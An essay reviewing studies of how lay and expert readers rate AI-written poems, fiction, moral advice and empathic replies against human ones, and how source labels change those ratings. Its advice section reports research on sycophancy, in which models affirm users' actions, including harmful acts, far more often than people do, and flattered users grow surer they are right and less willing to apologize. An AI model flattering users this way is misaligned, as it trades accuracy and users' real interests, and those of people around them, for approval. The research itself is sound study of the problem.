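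The chaplain, G. A. Studdert Kennedy, gave Richards permission to use the poem and said no critic could be harder on it than he was.

The poet and critic Steph Burt, writing in the Poetry Foundation's *Once More into the Steel Cage* (2012), says that Richards's readers preferred simpler, less admired poems to more complex, more admired ones. The figures mostly support this, with the large exception of Longfellow, who came last by a long way, with 5% of comments favorable and 92% hostile. Burt says that Richards wanted to bring students to prefer Donne to Longfellow, but going by these numbers they already did. Davis's guess was right about Millay but badly wrong about Longfellow, at least with that audience. Richards himself told readers not to rely on the percentages at all, because people had liked and disliked the poems for such different reasons.

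Most of Richards's readers were studying English for an honors degree, though people often cite him as proof of what untrained readers like. Most read each poem at least four times. They had a week, compared with minutes for Porter and Machery's raters, and still passed over Donne. More time and a year or two of study may not be enough to undo a preference for the easier poem.

Other researchers of the period made the weaker poems themselves. Abbott and Trabue, two American professors, published a test in 1921. For each question, the reader picks the best of four passages, a real poet's original and three spoiled versions of it. An unsigned editorial of the 1920s, *A Question of Standards*, gives an example. In Carl Sandburg's short poem, the fog arrives "on little cat feet", looks over the harbor and moves on. The spoiled version contains a question about who sends the fog and an answer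 about an all-seeing Eye.

In the early 1920s, ninety University of Michigan seniors who were about to become English teachers took a test built this way. They picked the original 53% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. As a group, then, they could tell good from bad, but in nearly half of their answers they chose a deliberately damaged version.

In the late 1930s, Rigg's *Measuring the Ability to Judge Poetry* used pairs instead of sets of four, matching each real passage with a deliberately inferior parody. The typical high-school student got 20 or 21 of the 40 pairs right, which is what guessing would produce. The typical undergraduate got about 26, and the typical expert about 36. Rigg had used the experts' opinions to check the test, so their high scores partly reflect how he built it. A quarter of the high-school students beat the average undergraduate, so training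 wasn't the only factor.

The editorial objects that such tests measure readers' schooling, arguing that a student in 1850 would probably have picked the all-seeing Eye over the cat feet because good verse sounded like that then. This is a fair objection to any claim that the tests measure natural taste. It may also explain why lay and expert readers differ, since they have spent years learning to notice different things.

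The older tests don't quite match the ChatGPT result. Rigg's high-school students had no preference between poem and parody, whereas Porter and Machery's readers clearly preferred the imitations. One likely reason is that Rigg was trying to write badly, while ChatGPT's poems, despite their faults, have a steady beat, rhyme properly and stick to one mood.

### The same pages in front of both kinds of reader

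Fiction has produced even more contradictory results than poetry. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, collected five sets of stories that other researchers had asked people to rate, 1,471 stories and 101 readers in all. For four of the sets they report how often readers favored the AI text:

| AI model | Human writers | Readers | AI text favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large, a small model trained further for the task | Ordinary writers | Business students | 57.6% |
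| Twelve language models | Writing students | Literature students | 23.0% |
| GPT-4 | The novelist Patricio Pron | Literary critics and other experts | 13.1% |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | Authors of *New Yorker* stories | Critics and professional writers | 2.2% |

In the last two columns, the readers further down the table know more about literature and like the AI fiction less, but they were also comparing it with work by better human writers. These figures can't show whether a business student would also have preferred a *New Yorker* story to one by GPT-3.5.

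Separating the two explanations requires both kinds of reader to judge the same texts. Chakrabarty and colleagues, whose work on literary passages was discussed earlier, ran such an experiment and reported it in full in March 2026. They recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing MFA programs to imitate celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For each of 50 authors, three writers each wrote a passage of up to 450 words, working from 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of the content. They had no time limit and earned $75 a passage.

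GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all leading models in 2024, got the same instructions. The researchers paired each human passage with an AI passage on the same content. The judges were the MFA writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. Three MFA writers and 19 general readers judged each pair without knowing which passages were AI-written. They chose the better-written passage and, in a separate task, read the author's original passage and chose the one closer to the author's style.

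On quality, the MFA readers preferred the human passages, while the general readers preferred the AI passages. The odds ratio was 0.13 for the MFA readers and 1.82 for the general readers, where a value below 1 favors the human passage. These ratios are the square of the plain odds, so the MFA readers picked the AI passage about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%. Both groups judged the same pairs, so the writers' talent can't explain why they disagreed.

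### Training on one author's books

The researchers then fine-tuned, or further trained, a separate version of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors from the study. They bought each author's books, cut them into short excerpts and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one. They then trained the model to turn the descriptions back into the original excerpts. They left the passages that the human writers had imitated out of the training data, and checked that the new models weren't just copying text from the books.

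| What readers judged | MFA readers: odds ratio | AI picked | General readers: odds ratio | AI picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted AI | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Style, prompted AI | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Quality, fine-tuned AI | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Style, fine-tuned AI | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

After the AI was fine-tuned, the MFA readers switched to preferring its text, strongly on style but less so on quality, where they chose it between about 52% and 63% of the time, allowing for sampling error. The general readers had already leaned toward the AI text, and their preference grew much stronger. Chakrabarty and colleagues also report that readers preferred the AI passages on quality more often than not for 28 of the 30 authors, but that count pools all the readers. Because general readers outnumbered MFA readers seven to one, it mostly reflects general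 readers' preferences.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, used the same writing task and 28 experts, with 131 lay judges. They report that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases before the AI was fine-tuned and AI writing in 62% afterward. These figures are further from an even split than those in the table, partly because the researchers settled each pair by a majority vote of three experts, which tends to widen a lead.

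They also interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them they had preferred AI passages. Many said they no longer trusted themselves to recognize good writing, and some began to think the value of writing lies in the process and the intention behind it.

The writers needn't have taken the result so hard. They were imitating another author's voice for a page or two at most, on a plot they hadn't chosen, while the model had been trained on everything that author had published. When experts preferred the fine-tuned passages, they may have been responding to habits of rhythm and phrasing that the prize-winning author had developed over a career. Readers also didn't compare the AI passages with the prize-winners' own. Those originals served only as a reference for style, because readers might have recognized them or found them online.

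### How far clichés explain it

The experts may have disliked the prompted passages so much because they sounded machine-written. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran everything through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, and it flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, the MFA readers were less likely to pick those with higher Pangram scores for quality, and the odds fell by a factor of about seven from the bottom of the scale to the top. The general readers didn't mark down passages with high scores.

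The density of clichés in a passage accounted for 16.4% of the link between looking like AI and losing the experts' vote. After fine-tuning, that fell to 1.3%, which is not statistically different from zero. The paper attributes the experts' reversal to the removal of such quirks, but its results support a weaker claim. Clichés and two other measured features of style together accounted for only about a quarter of the link, so the experts were mostly reacting to something the researchers didn't measure.

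People who read for pleasure may also not see a stock phrase as a fault. It is quick to understand, and it became common because it once worked well. Writing students see far more stock phrases than most people do and learn to cut them, so both groups can notice the same phrase but judge it differently.

The two groups also differed in how much their members agreed with one another. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), the MFA readers' agreement about quality was 0.41 for the prompted passages and 0.67 for the fine-tuned ones. For the general readers, it was 0.08 and 0.12. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the general readers' low agreement, because everyone had to justify each choice in writing and the researchers screened out people who rushed or gave empty reasons. The researchers attributed it to varied tastes. The general readers' 57% therefore reflects a slight shared preference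 amid wide disagreement, and one reader's choice is a poor predictor of another's.

### What each group looks for

Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that lay judges' written justifications were mostly about flow, organization and clarity. These judges would say that a passage was easier to follow, or that it moved them, without explaining how. Experts wrote about narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and whether these served the meaning of the piece.

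People's stated reasons aren't always their real ones, so it helps that Marco and colleagues inferred readers' tastes from their ratings. They measured 17 features of every story in their collection, including sentence length, variety of vocabulary, reading difficulty, range of topics and how much the mood changes. For each reader, they trained a simple program to predict which of two stories that person had rated higher. The features each program relied on gave a rough profile of that reader's taste.

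The researchers sorted these profiles into two clusters using only the profiles themselves, and the clusters largely matched the readers' backgrounds. Lay readers mostly fell into one and critics and professional writers into the other, with literature students spread across both. Sentence structure, vocabulary and readability mattered most in the mainly lay cluster, while range of topics, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and the handling of emotion mattered most in the expert cluster. The stories that experts favored tended to be less cheerful, shift more between moods, and move less predictably from one sentence to the next.

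The lay profile complicates Porter and Machery's account of simplicity. In the one set where lay readers favored AI, the AI stories had longer sentences, more nested clauses and a wider vocabulary, yet scored as easier to read. Those readers seem to have liked prose that looked accomplished but took little effort to read. The imitation Dickinson is similar, since it sounds solemn and leaves nothing to work out, but Marco and colleagues studied only short fiction, and poetry may be different.

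Their method also finds associations, which may not be causes. No one tested whether lay readers liked a story more when it was rewritten with longer sentences. Some of the features probably stand in for things that are harder to count, such as whether a character is believable.

Even so, the two studies and the poetry results agree that lay readers give more weight to qualities they notice in a text straight away, while experts value qualities that take practice to notice. The models of 2024 were poor at producing those qualities until they were fine-tuned. These findings don't settle whether that practice gives experts' taste any authority over other people's.

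### A newspaper quiz

In March 2026 *The New York Times* published an online quiz by Kevin Roose and Stuart Thompson that showed readers passages by people and by AI and asked which they preferred. More than 86,000 people took part and 54% preferred the AI text, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues, who cite the quiz as support for their own results.

With that many people, sampling error is well under one percentage point. But the participants were followers of a particular newspaper who chose to take a quiz about AI, so they don't represent readers in general. The newspaper also chose the passages, and a lead of four points over an even split could easily vanish with a different selection. The result shows that a large and presumably well-read crowd outside the laboratory can lean toward AI text, but not how strongly other readers do.

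Read argues in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* that the quiz is a deeply defective experiment, and also objects to such quizzes in general. Anyone taking one knows that an AI wrote some of the passages, and most people want to prefer the human's. On this view, they first guess from the style which passage is human, then prefer it. Many think of AI prose as strange or clumsy, so they assume a human wrote the smooth passage and vote for it. Their votes for AI writing would then come from a mistaken idea of what it sounds like, rather than a taste for it.

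Porter and Machery propose the reverse order, in which readers first like a poem and then assume a human wrote it. Read could well be right about the quiz, since participants were thinking about authorship throughout and the lead was small.

The explanation works less well for the poetry experiment. About two-thirds of the raters had been told that all ten poems came from the same kind of author, so unless they disbelieved this, guesses about authorship gave them no reason to score one poem above another. For guesses by the remaining third to produce the whole 1.05-point lead, ChatGPT's poems would have had to lead by about three points in that group, on a scale from one to seven. Guesses about authorship may have contributed, but most of the preference must have come from the poems.

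## Advice: when the better-rated answer is not the better advice

A reader who prefers ChatGPT's imitation of Dickinson to a real Dickinson poem has had whatever pleasure it gives by the time they rate it, but the value of advice depends mostly on what happens after someone acts on it. Researchers have still tested AI advice much as they test AI poems, by showing people two texts and asking which is better.

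### Blind ratings of moral advice

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, compared moral explanations, which are not quite advice. They asked 68 students in an introductory philosophy course why each of ten acts was or wasn't wrong, and kept the best answer for each act. The acts included robbing someone at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 answered each question once, in no more than 600 characters. A sample of 286 US adults then compared the answers in pairs, without knowing that a computer had written any of them.

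Raters favored GPT-4 over the student on seven of ten qualities, including fairness and trustworthiness. Its biggest lead was for intelligence, and it had no lead for compassion. The overall effect size was r = 0.64, which the paper calls large, but this kind of r mainly measures how consistently people leaned toward GPT-4, not how far. The median rater scored 1.4 on a scale from -10 (preferring the student in every pair) to 10 (preferring GPT-4 in every pair).

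GPT-4's answers were also about 25% longer than the students'. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply to the study, attributes GPT-4's higher ratings to wording. That seems plausible for these questions in particular. Nearly everyone agrees that armed robbery is wrong, so raters were mostly judging how well each answer expressed a view they already held.

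In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) took 50 questions from ten advice columns and showed each of 404 people one question with the columnist's answer and ChatGPT's. People found ChatGPT's answers more balanced, complete and empathetic.

A harder test compares AI advice with The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral dilemmas. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no clear difference in nuance. The test used 50 dilemmas and 900 raters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, which covered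 an earlier version of the paper. GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which may explain part of its higher ratings.

### The Wharton studies

In *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, Wharton researchers Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) tried to remove style from the comparison. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a model and adjusted their instructions until its answers matched his in length and layout. GPT-4 then answered 20 dilemmas that the column had published after its training. The raters were 100 people recruited online, a group of Wharton MBA students, and a panel of 18 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, 17 of whom responded.

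Some raters saw one answer at a time and scored its usefulness from 1 to 7. On that measure GPT-4 and Appiah were practically tied, with a standardized difference of 0.08 in GPT-4's favor (95% confidence interval -0.16 to 0.30). Others saw both answers and picked the more useful one. A later paper, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), reanalyzed these results and added an experiment with 642 people recruited online and split into three groups.

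| Who chose | What they knew | AI advice chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Lay readers, 2023 | Both answers, no sources | 59.6% |
| MBA students, 2023 | Both answers, no sources | 51.3% |
| Ethics experts, 2023 | Both answers, no sources | 55.5% |
| Lay readers, later experiment | Both answers, no sources | 53.7% |
| Lay readers, later experiment | Both answers, with sources | 46.8% |
| Lay readers, later experiment | Only the dilemma | 27.4% |

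The experts' result is imprecise, since only 11 experts made paired choices and the confidence interval runs from about 34% to 75%. They could have clearly preferred either adviser without the study detecting it.

In the last row, people picked a human expert over ChatGPT in 72.6% of their choices across all the dilemmas. This is widely misreported as about 72% of people not wanting ethical advice from AI. The group that saw only the dilemmas said whose advice they would prefer to receive, while the other two groups said which answer was more useful. The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% may therefore come partly from reading good advice and partly from the change of question. The comparison between 46.8% and 53.7% is cleaner, since only the labels changed.

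In four dilemmas, people were less likely to pick the AI after seeing its advice. These were relatively unemotional questions, such as whether leaving your things on a beach early in the morning reserves the spot. Appiah told the reader plainly what to do, whereas GPT-4's answers were more abstract.

### What a rating of advice leaves out

One of the 20 letters came from a man whose trust fund paid him $25,000 a month. He had been with his spouse, a hard-working doctor, for 15 years and had always claimed to be a consultant. He asked whether he should tell the truth. GPT-4 leaned toward telling the truth and assured him that his spouse's love had nothing to do with his money.

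Whether this is good advice depends largely on the spouse. The doctor might forgive him, or might think about 15 years of long shifts and leave. Neither the raters nor GPT-4 could know which. Terwiesch and Meincke write that they would have preferred to ask the letter writers, but the column prints letters anonymously, so they asked raters to imagine having the problem themselves.

The studies therefore measure perceived quality, which is how good advice seems to someone reading it. Actual quality is how well things tend to go for the people affected when someone follows the advice, compared with how they would have gone without it. The definition includes "tend to" because sound advice sometimes turns out badly.

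Someone who likes bad advice may follow it and lose a friend or a marriage. The advice may also harm other people. The doctor has more at stake in that letter than anyone who rated the reply.

In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the ratings for a different reason. Appiah thinks hard about each answer, and Marcus sees no reason to trust the average judgment of people who are paid to rate it and read it quickly. In the same article, Terwiesch concedes that a persuasive adviser can persuade you that the advice is good. Maximilian Maier, whose research found that models show stronger biases than people in some moral judgments, told PsyPost that higher ratings don't make AI advice sounder.

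These objections show only that ratings could be wrong. Most adults have had quarrels and kept secrets, and have some idea of what helps. If their errors were random, averaging hundreds of ratings would remove most of them, and the better-rated advice would usually be better. Ratings are a poor guide if people consistently like something that makes advice worse. The best-studied candidate is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

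### How much AI models take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, approve of what a user has done or plans to do. They used another language model, whose labels they had checked against people's, to sort the answers into those that explicitly affirmed the user's action and those that explicitly didn't. They then calculated the share of these answers that affirmed it.

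They used three sets of prompts:

- **General requests for advice (3,027).** People affirmed the user in 39% of cases. The models' rate was "48% higher", which seems to mean 48 percentage points, or about 87%.
- **Posts from r/AmITheAsshole (2,000).** On this Reddit forum, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had said yes, so the human rate was 0% by design. The models affirmed the poster in 51% of cases.
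- **Statements about harmful acts (6,560).** These included lying and forging a signature. The models affirmed 47%.

A Reddit user asked about leaving their trash hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The Decoder reports that the top human reply was that people should take their trash home because there are no bins. GPT-4o answered that the user wasn't in the wrong, praised their intention to clean up, and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

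Reddit may be an unfair standard, because people on that forum enjoy criticizing strangers. Cheng and colleagues report that their result held when they used paid online raters instead. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* and make a better comparison. They had people discuss a decision about giving money to charity, either with ChatGPT-5.5 or with another participant who had nearly the same instructions. By Cheng and colleagues' scoring method, ChatGPT affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, and human advisers did so in 47%. Both almost never disagreed outright.

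### What flattering advice did to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum where the community had blamed the person asking. They read either a reply that took their side or one that didn't. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds of live chat with a model set up either to affirm what they did or to question it.

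Afterward, everyone rated on seven-point scales how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair things. After the live chats, people whose model had affirmed them felt 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to make repairs. The effects were larger for the imagined conflicts, at 1.5 to 2 points for feeling right and 1 to 1.5 points for repair. When participants in the imagined conflicts wrote a message to the other person, 75% of those who had read a challenging reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

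People rated the quality of the flattering advice 9% to 15% higher across the experiments, trusted the model more, and were about 13% more inclined to return with similar questions. Some called it "objective" or "fair". People thought better of the same advice when told that a human had written it, but the flattery affected their judgment equally whether the advice was labeled as human or AI.

In the live chats, flattery raised the quality rating by about half a point and people's belief that they were right by a full point. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a developer who sees only a modest gain in ratings could miss a bigger increase in how sure users are that they are right.

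A possible mechanism is that the flattering replies mentioned the other person, and what that person might think, less often than the challenging replies. Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel usually knows their own side already, so a reply that leaves out the other side may feel supportive but tell them nothing new.

The experiments had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The gap between the groups could therefore come from flattery making people surer of themselves, criticism making them less sure, or both. In the live chats, no outside judge had decided who was to blame. Some of those 800 people were presumably in the right, and for them an apology might have been a mistake. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem if one accepts Reddit's judgment of who was at fault, but participants had no real relationship at stake.

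### A quarrel rated twice

Suppose Nora has promised to help her friend Jess move house. At eight on the morning of the move, Nora cancels because she has slept badly, and Jess texts back that she should have known better than to rely on Nora. That evening Nora describes all this to a chatbot, which gives her two answers and asks which she prefers.

One answer says that Nora was right to respect her limits, that the text was unkind, and that she can wait for Jess to get in touch. The other says that a bad night is a real reason to cancel, but that Jess had a van for the day and no time to find anyone else. It suggests that Nora apologize for the late notice before she brings up the text. Nora gives the validating answer 6 out of 7 and the challenging one 4. When she rates them, the challenging answer stings and hasn't yet helped her.

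Suppose Nora follows the validating answer. A month later Jess still hasn't written, and Nora lowers that answer's rating to 3. If she had apologized instead, Jess might have said sorry for the text, and Nora might now give the challenging answer a 6. That would reverse the order of her original ratings, even though neither answer had changed.

But Nora can live through only one of these months, so her later rating covers only the answer she followed. That rating may also be wrong. If the validating answer convinced her that Jess was a bad friend, she might be glad the friendship ended and still give the answer a 6. Nobody has asked Jess, who might see things very differently.

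The validating answer could also have been the right one. Perhaps Jess takes all her friends' help for granted and insults them when they're tired, in which case an apology would have encouraged her. A good adviser might then have taken Nora's side too, but a sycophantic one would have taken it whatever kind of friend Jess was, so Nora can't tell from its agreement whether she was right.

### Whether people follow the advice

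Poor advice does little damage if people ignore it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested whether people follow a chatbot's advice because of the reasons it gives. They asked 1,269 people whether to push a stranger off a bridge into the path of a runaway trolley to save five others. Before answering, participants read advice for or against pushing, attributed either to ChatGPT or to "a moral advisor". Half the versions of the advice included an argument.

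| Supposed adviser | Argument included | Said pushing is right, after advice to push | Said pushing is right, after advice not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |

The direction of the advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points. Whether the advice included an argument made no detectable difference, and neither did who gave it, although people found advice with an argument more plausible. Krügel and colleagues think people find moral dilemmas uncomfortable, so they welcome any way out and justify their decision afterward. Among people who followed the advice, those who believed it came from ChatGPT attributed less moral authority to the adviser but found the same words more plausible.

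ChatGPT wrote both the advice to push and the advice not to push, in December 2022. Which one it gave depended on how the question was worded, so the advice people followed was close to random. Later versions may lean more consistently one way. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas moved toward saving the greater number from one version to the next.

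People are probably easier to sway on a strange dilemma with nothing at stake than on a problem in their own lives. They may also pay more attention to reasons than Krügel and colleagues' result suggests. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. The two findings are compatible, since readers can reject a bad reason but can supply their own when advice comes with none.

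Participants in Maier and colleagues' charity experiment made a real decision about how much of any winnings from a £97 lottery to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. They knew whether they would be talking to ChatGPT or a person, though many of those who talked to a person came to doubt it. They rated ChatGPT far above the human advisers, with standardised differences of 0.98 for being rational, 0.92 for trustworthiness and 0.89 for the quality of the advice. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. A moderate effect is still possible, because the result for ChatGPT is consistent with anything from a drop of about £10 to a rise of about £1 compared with no advice.

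This looks like the opposite of what happened on the bridge, but Krügel and colleagues gave people opposing recommendations, while ChatGPT and the human advisers in the charity experiment suggested nearly the same amount on average, £36.70 and £35.90. When the researchers asked ChatGPT directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it lowered its suggestion to roughly what its users had in mind. An adviser that adapts this much to the person asking won't change many decisions, even if it is able to.

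### How to tell whether AI advice is good

None of this shows that AI advice is bad, since advice can be both pleasant and right. Chatbots are also trained on more text about leases, symptoms and family feuds than any friend has read. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked AI answers about well-being above the most popular Reddit answers, both overall and for effectiveness. But they also preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, so their ratings may not track a model's general ability very closely.

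Financial advice is easier to judge by an outside standard. According to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice*, following AI advice would bring people's saving and spending more in line with standard economic models, although the advice handles sudden changes in income poorly. Stanford's business school describes simulations in which most users over 30 who followed AI advice built up meaningful savings, and many retired with more than $1 million. About 40% of the real people who had written the prompts had less than $10,000. The AI also raised things people hadn't asked about, as a good adviser would and a flatterer might not. For example, keeping some money within easy reach came up in 83% of answers and 6% of questions. However, the simulated users followed the advice for decades, which real people may not do.

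*People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to outcome evidence for advice on personal problems. The trial, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, involved 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the follow-up came two weeks later, and the figure was still 60% for serious problems and high-stakes recommendations. In the long run, the well-being of people who discussed these personal topics was no better than that of a comparison group who had casual conversations with the AI.

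That result is disappointing, given how readily people took the advice, but well-being is a crude measure of whether advice was good. Someone who finally books a medical test or tells a spouse about a trust fund may feel worse two weeks later and be better off in a year. A more informative trial would recruit people who already have a decision to make and randomly assign them to an AI adviser, a human adviser or no adviser. Participants would say at the start what a good result would be, and researchers would check months later whether they got it, such as a smaller debt or a friendship restored after a quarrel. When the advice concerned a quarrel, the researchers would also need to ask the friend how things had turned out.

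## What changes when people know or choose the source

People who take a problem to a friend or a chatbot know who is answering and have usually chosen whom to ask, unlike readers in a blind comparison. Both facts change how they respond to the answer.

### The same words under two labels

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the nine studies mentioned earlier, in which 6,282 people valued AI-written replies less when they thought an AI had sent them. In the first, 725 people described a recent emotional experience. The researchers told some that an AI was composing a reply and others that another participant was. After 60 seconds, everyone received a reply from GPT-4. People who thought a person had written their reply found it more empathic, by a standardized difference of 0.34.

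Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated this study at Stanford with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The difference was 0.47 among the 272 people left after exclusions. That sample is too small to show that the effect has grown, but it did appear again with a different model. The AI label lowered ratings, but replies with that label still averaged above 8 out of 10 for empathy.

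The label matters more for some kinds of empathy than for others. Psychologists often distinguish between understanding what someone feels, sharing the feeling, and caring enough to want to help. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, Rubin and colleagues also had the model write replies that each emphasized one of these. People rated replies that mainly showed understanding almost the same under either label, but rated replies that expressed shared feeling or concern higher if they thought a person had written them. Zhao found a similar pattern.

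The result for medical advice is similar. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, the AI label lowered ratings of reliability about as much as ratings of empathy but had no effect on how easy people found the advice to understand. Readers have more reason to go by the label when judging reliability, because it is harder for them to assess on their own than clarity. Advice labeled as the joint work of a human and an AI scored no better than advice labeled as AI alone.

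Even a suspicion of AI can lower ratings. Some of Rubin and colleagues' participants thought a person had replied but suspected that the person had used AI, though nobody had suggested it. The stronger their suspicion, the less empathic they found the reply. Zhao's smaller study found no clear sign of this. A man who writes condolences in his second language and has a chatbot fix the grammar might therefore seem less sympathetic to a reader who suspects he used AI, even though the sympathy is his own.

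Rubin and colleagues also let people choose between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a human. Many chose to wait, and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem reports that people were willing to wait days or weeks. Those who waited expected a human to understand them better and care more, while those who chose the AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious. Some people chose to wait just to have a human read what they had written, without getting a reply, so they can't have been hoping for better writing.

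### When the text outweighs the label

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked participants to describe a complex situation they were dealing with, then gave them a reply from either a person or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time. The researchers labeled some replies correctly and others incorrectly. Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. The two effects roughly canceled out, so correctly labeled AI and human replies did about equally well, as Ovsyannikova and colleagues point out.

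GPT-4 kept its lead in both experiments by Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*. The texts were short pieces of advice to a friend who might be about to break up with a partner. In the first experiment, 641 people rated them on a five-point scale, with these average scores for overall quality:

| Real author | Labeled human | No label | Labeled AI |
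|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| GPT-4 | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |

GPT-4's advice scored higher than human advice when both were labeled correctly, and the effect of the labels was small enough to be due to chance. But the researchers excluded 288 of the original 931 participants for failing to recall correctly what they had been told about the author, and some of those who remained may not have given the label much thought either.

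The second experiment showed the label on every page, with an icon of a person or a robot, and this time it clearly affected the ratings. Advice labeled as human averaged 3.91 for quality and advice labeled as AI averaged 3.60, a standardized difference of 0.26. The real author made about twice as much difference, with GPT-4's texts averaging 4.05 and the human ones 3.46. Festor and colleagues conclude that the evidence of a bias against AI is limited, which fits their first experiment better than their second.

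GPT-4 had no lead on one question, which asked whether the author seemed to have had similar feelings or experiences. In the second experiment, the AI label lowered scores on this question too.

Two features of the design probably helped GPT-4. The raters weren't facing a breakup, so they had less reason than Yin and colleagues' participants to care whether anyone sympathized. The texts came from an earlier study that had told both GPT-4 and the human writers to sound human, and Festor and colleagues used the 50 from each that readers had found most convincing. An AI label may lower ratings less when the text doesn't sound like AI.

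People may have more specific reasons to distrust AI on moral questions. Wenger and colleagues cite Myers and Everett (2025), who found that people expect an artificial moral adviser to be more utilitarian, meaning more willing to do whatever produces the best total result, even if it harms someone. They also found that people distrust utilitarian advisers. Some of the distrust may therefore come from how people expect an AI to reason. That expectation could be wrong, but it has some basis, since successive versions of ChatGPT became more utilitarian. Readers can check whether a piece of advice is utilitarian by looking at the reasons in it.

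### Choosing a person and rating the AI higher

The students in Wenger and colleagues' experiment tended to choose a human but rated the AI higher. However, they were only imagining their troubles, and undergraduates had written the human replies. People might choose differently if the problem were their own, or rate differently if the human replies were better.

Wenger and colleagues tested both possibilities. Their third experiment reused replies from Ovsyannikova and colleagues' work, including those by crisis-line volunteers. The AI's lead shrank from about 0.8 points to about 0.2 on the seven-point scale, and people chose the human 62.1% of the time. In the fourth experiment, 148 people wrote about six events in their own lives and said for each whether they wanted a reply from a person or from GPT-4o, knowing they would get replies to two of them. They chose a person 58.4% of the time,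 but later rated GPT-4o's replies about a quarter of a point higher.

These preferences are mild. In the first and fourth experiments, about a quarter of the participants chose the AI most of the time. Some people may have switched between the two sources out of curiosity, which would pull the average toward 50%.

Wenger and colleagues call the combination a paradox because people avoid the source that seems to do them more good. But the two preferences are compatible, just as someone can think a restaurant cooks better than her brother and still want him to make her birthday dinner. In their research, AI replies did not reliably score higher than good human replies on how connected people felt to the responder or how authentic the reply felt. People who chose a human may have cared more about connection and authenticity.

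### Five minutes with a stranger

Wenger and colleagues always gave people the source they had picked. In the two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather share it with an AI chatbot or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned each person a chatbot or another participant for a five-minute text conversation and told them which it was, so some people didn't get the partner they preferred. The AI was GPT-4o in the first experiment and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the second, which ran in March and April 2026. The main analysis covers 944 people.

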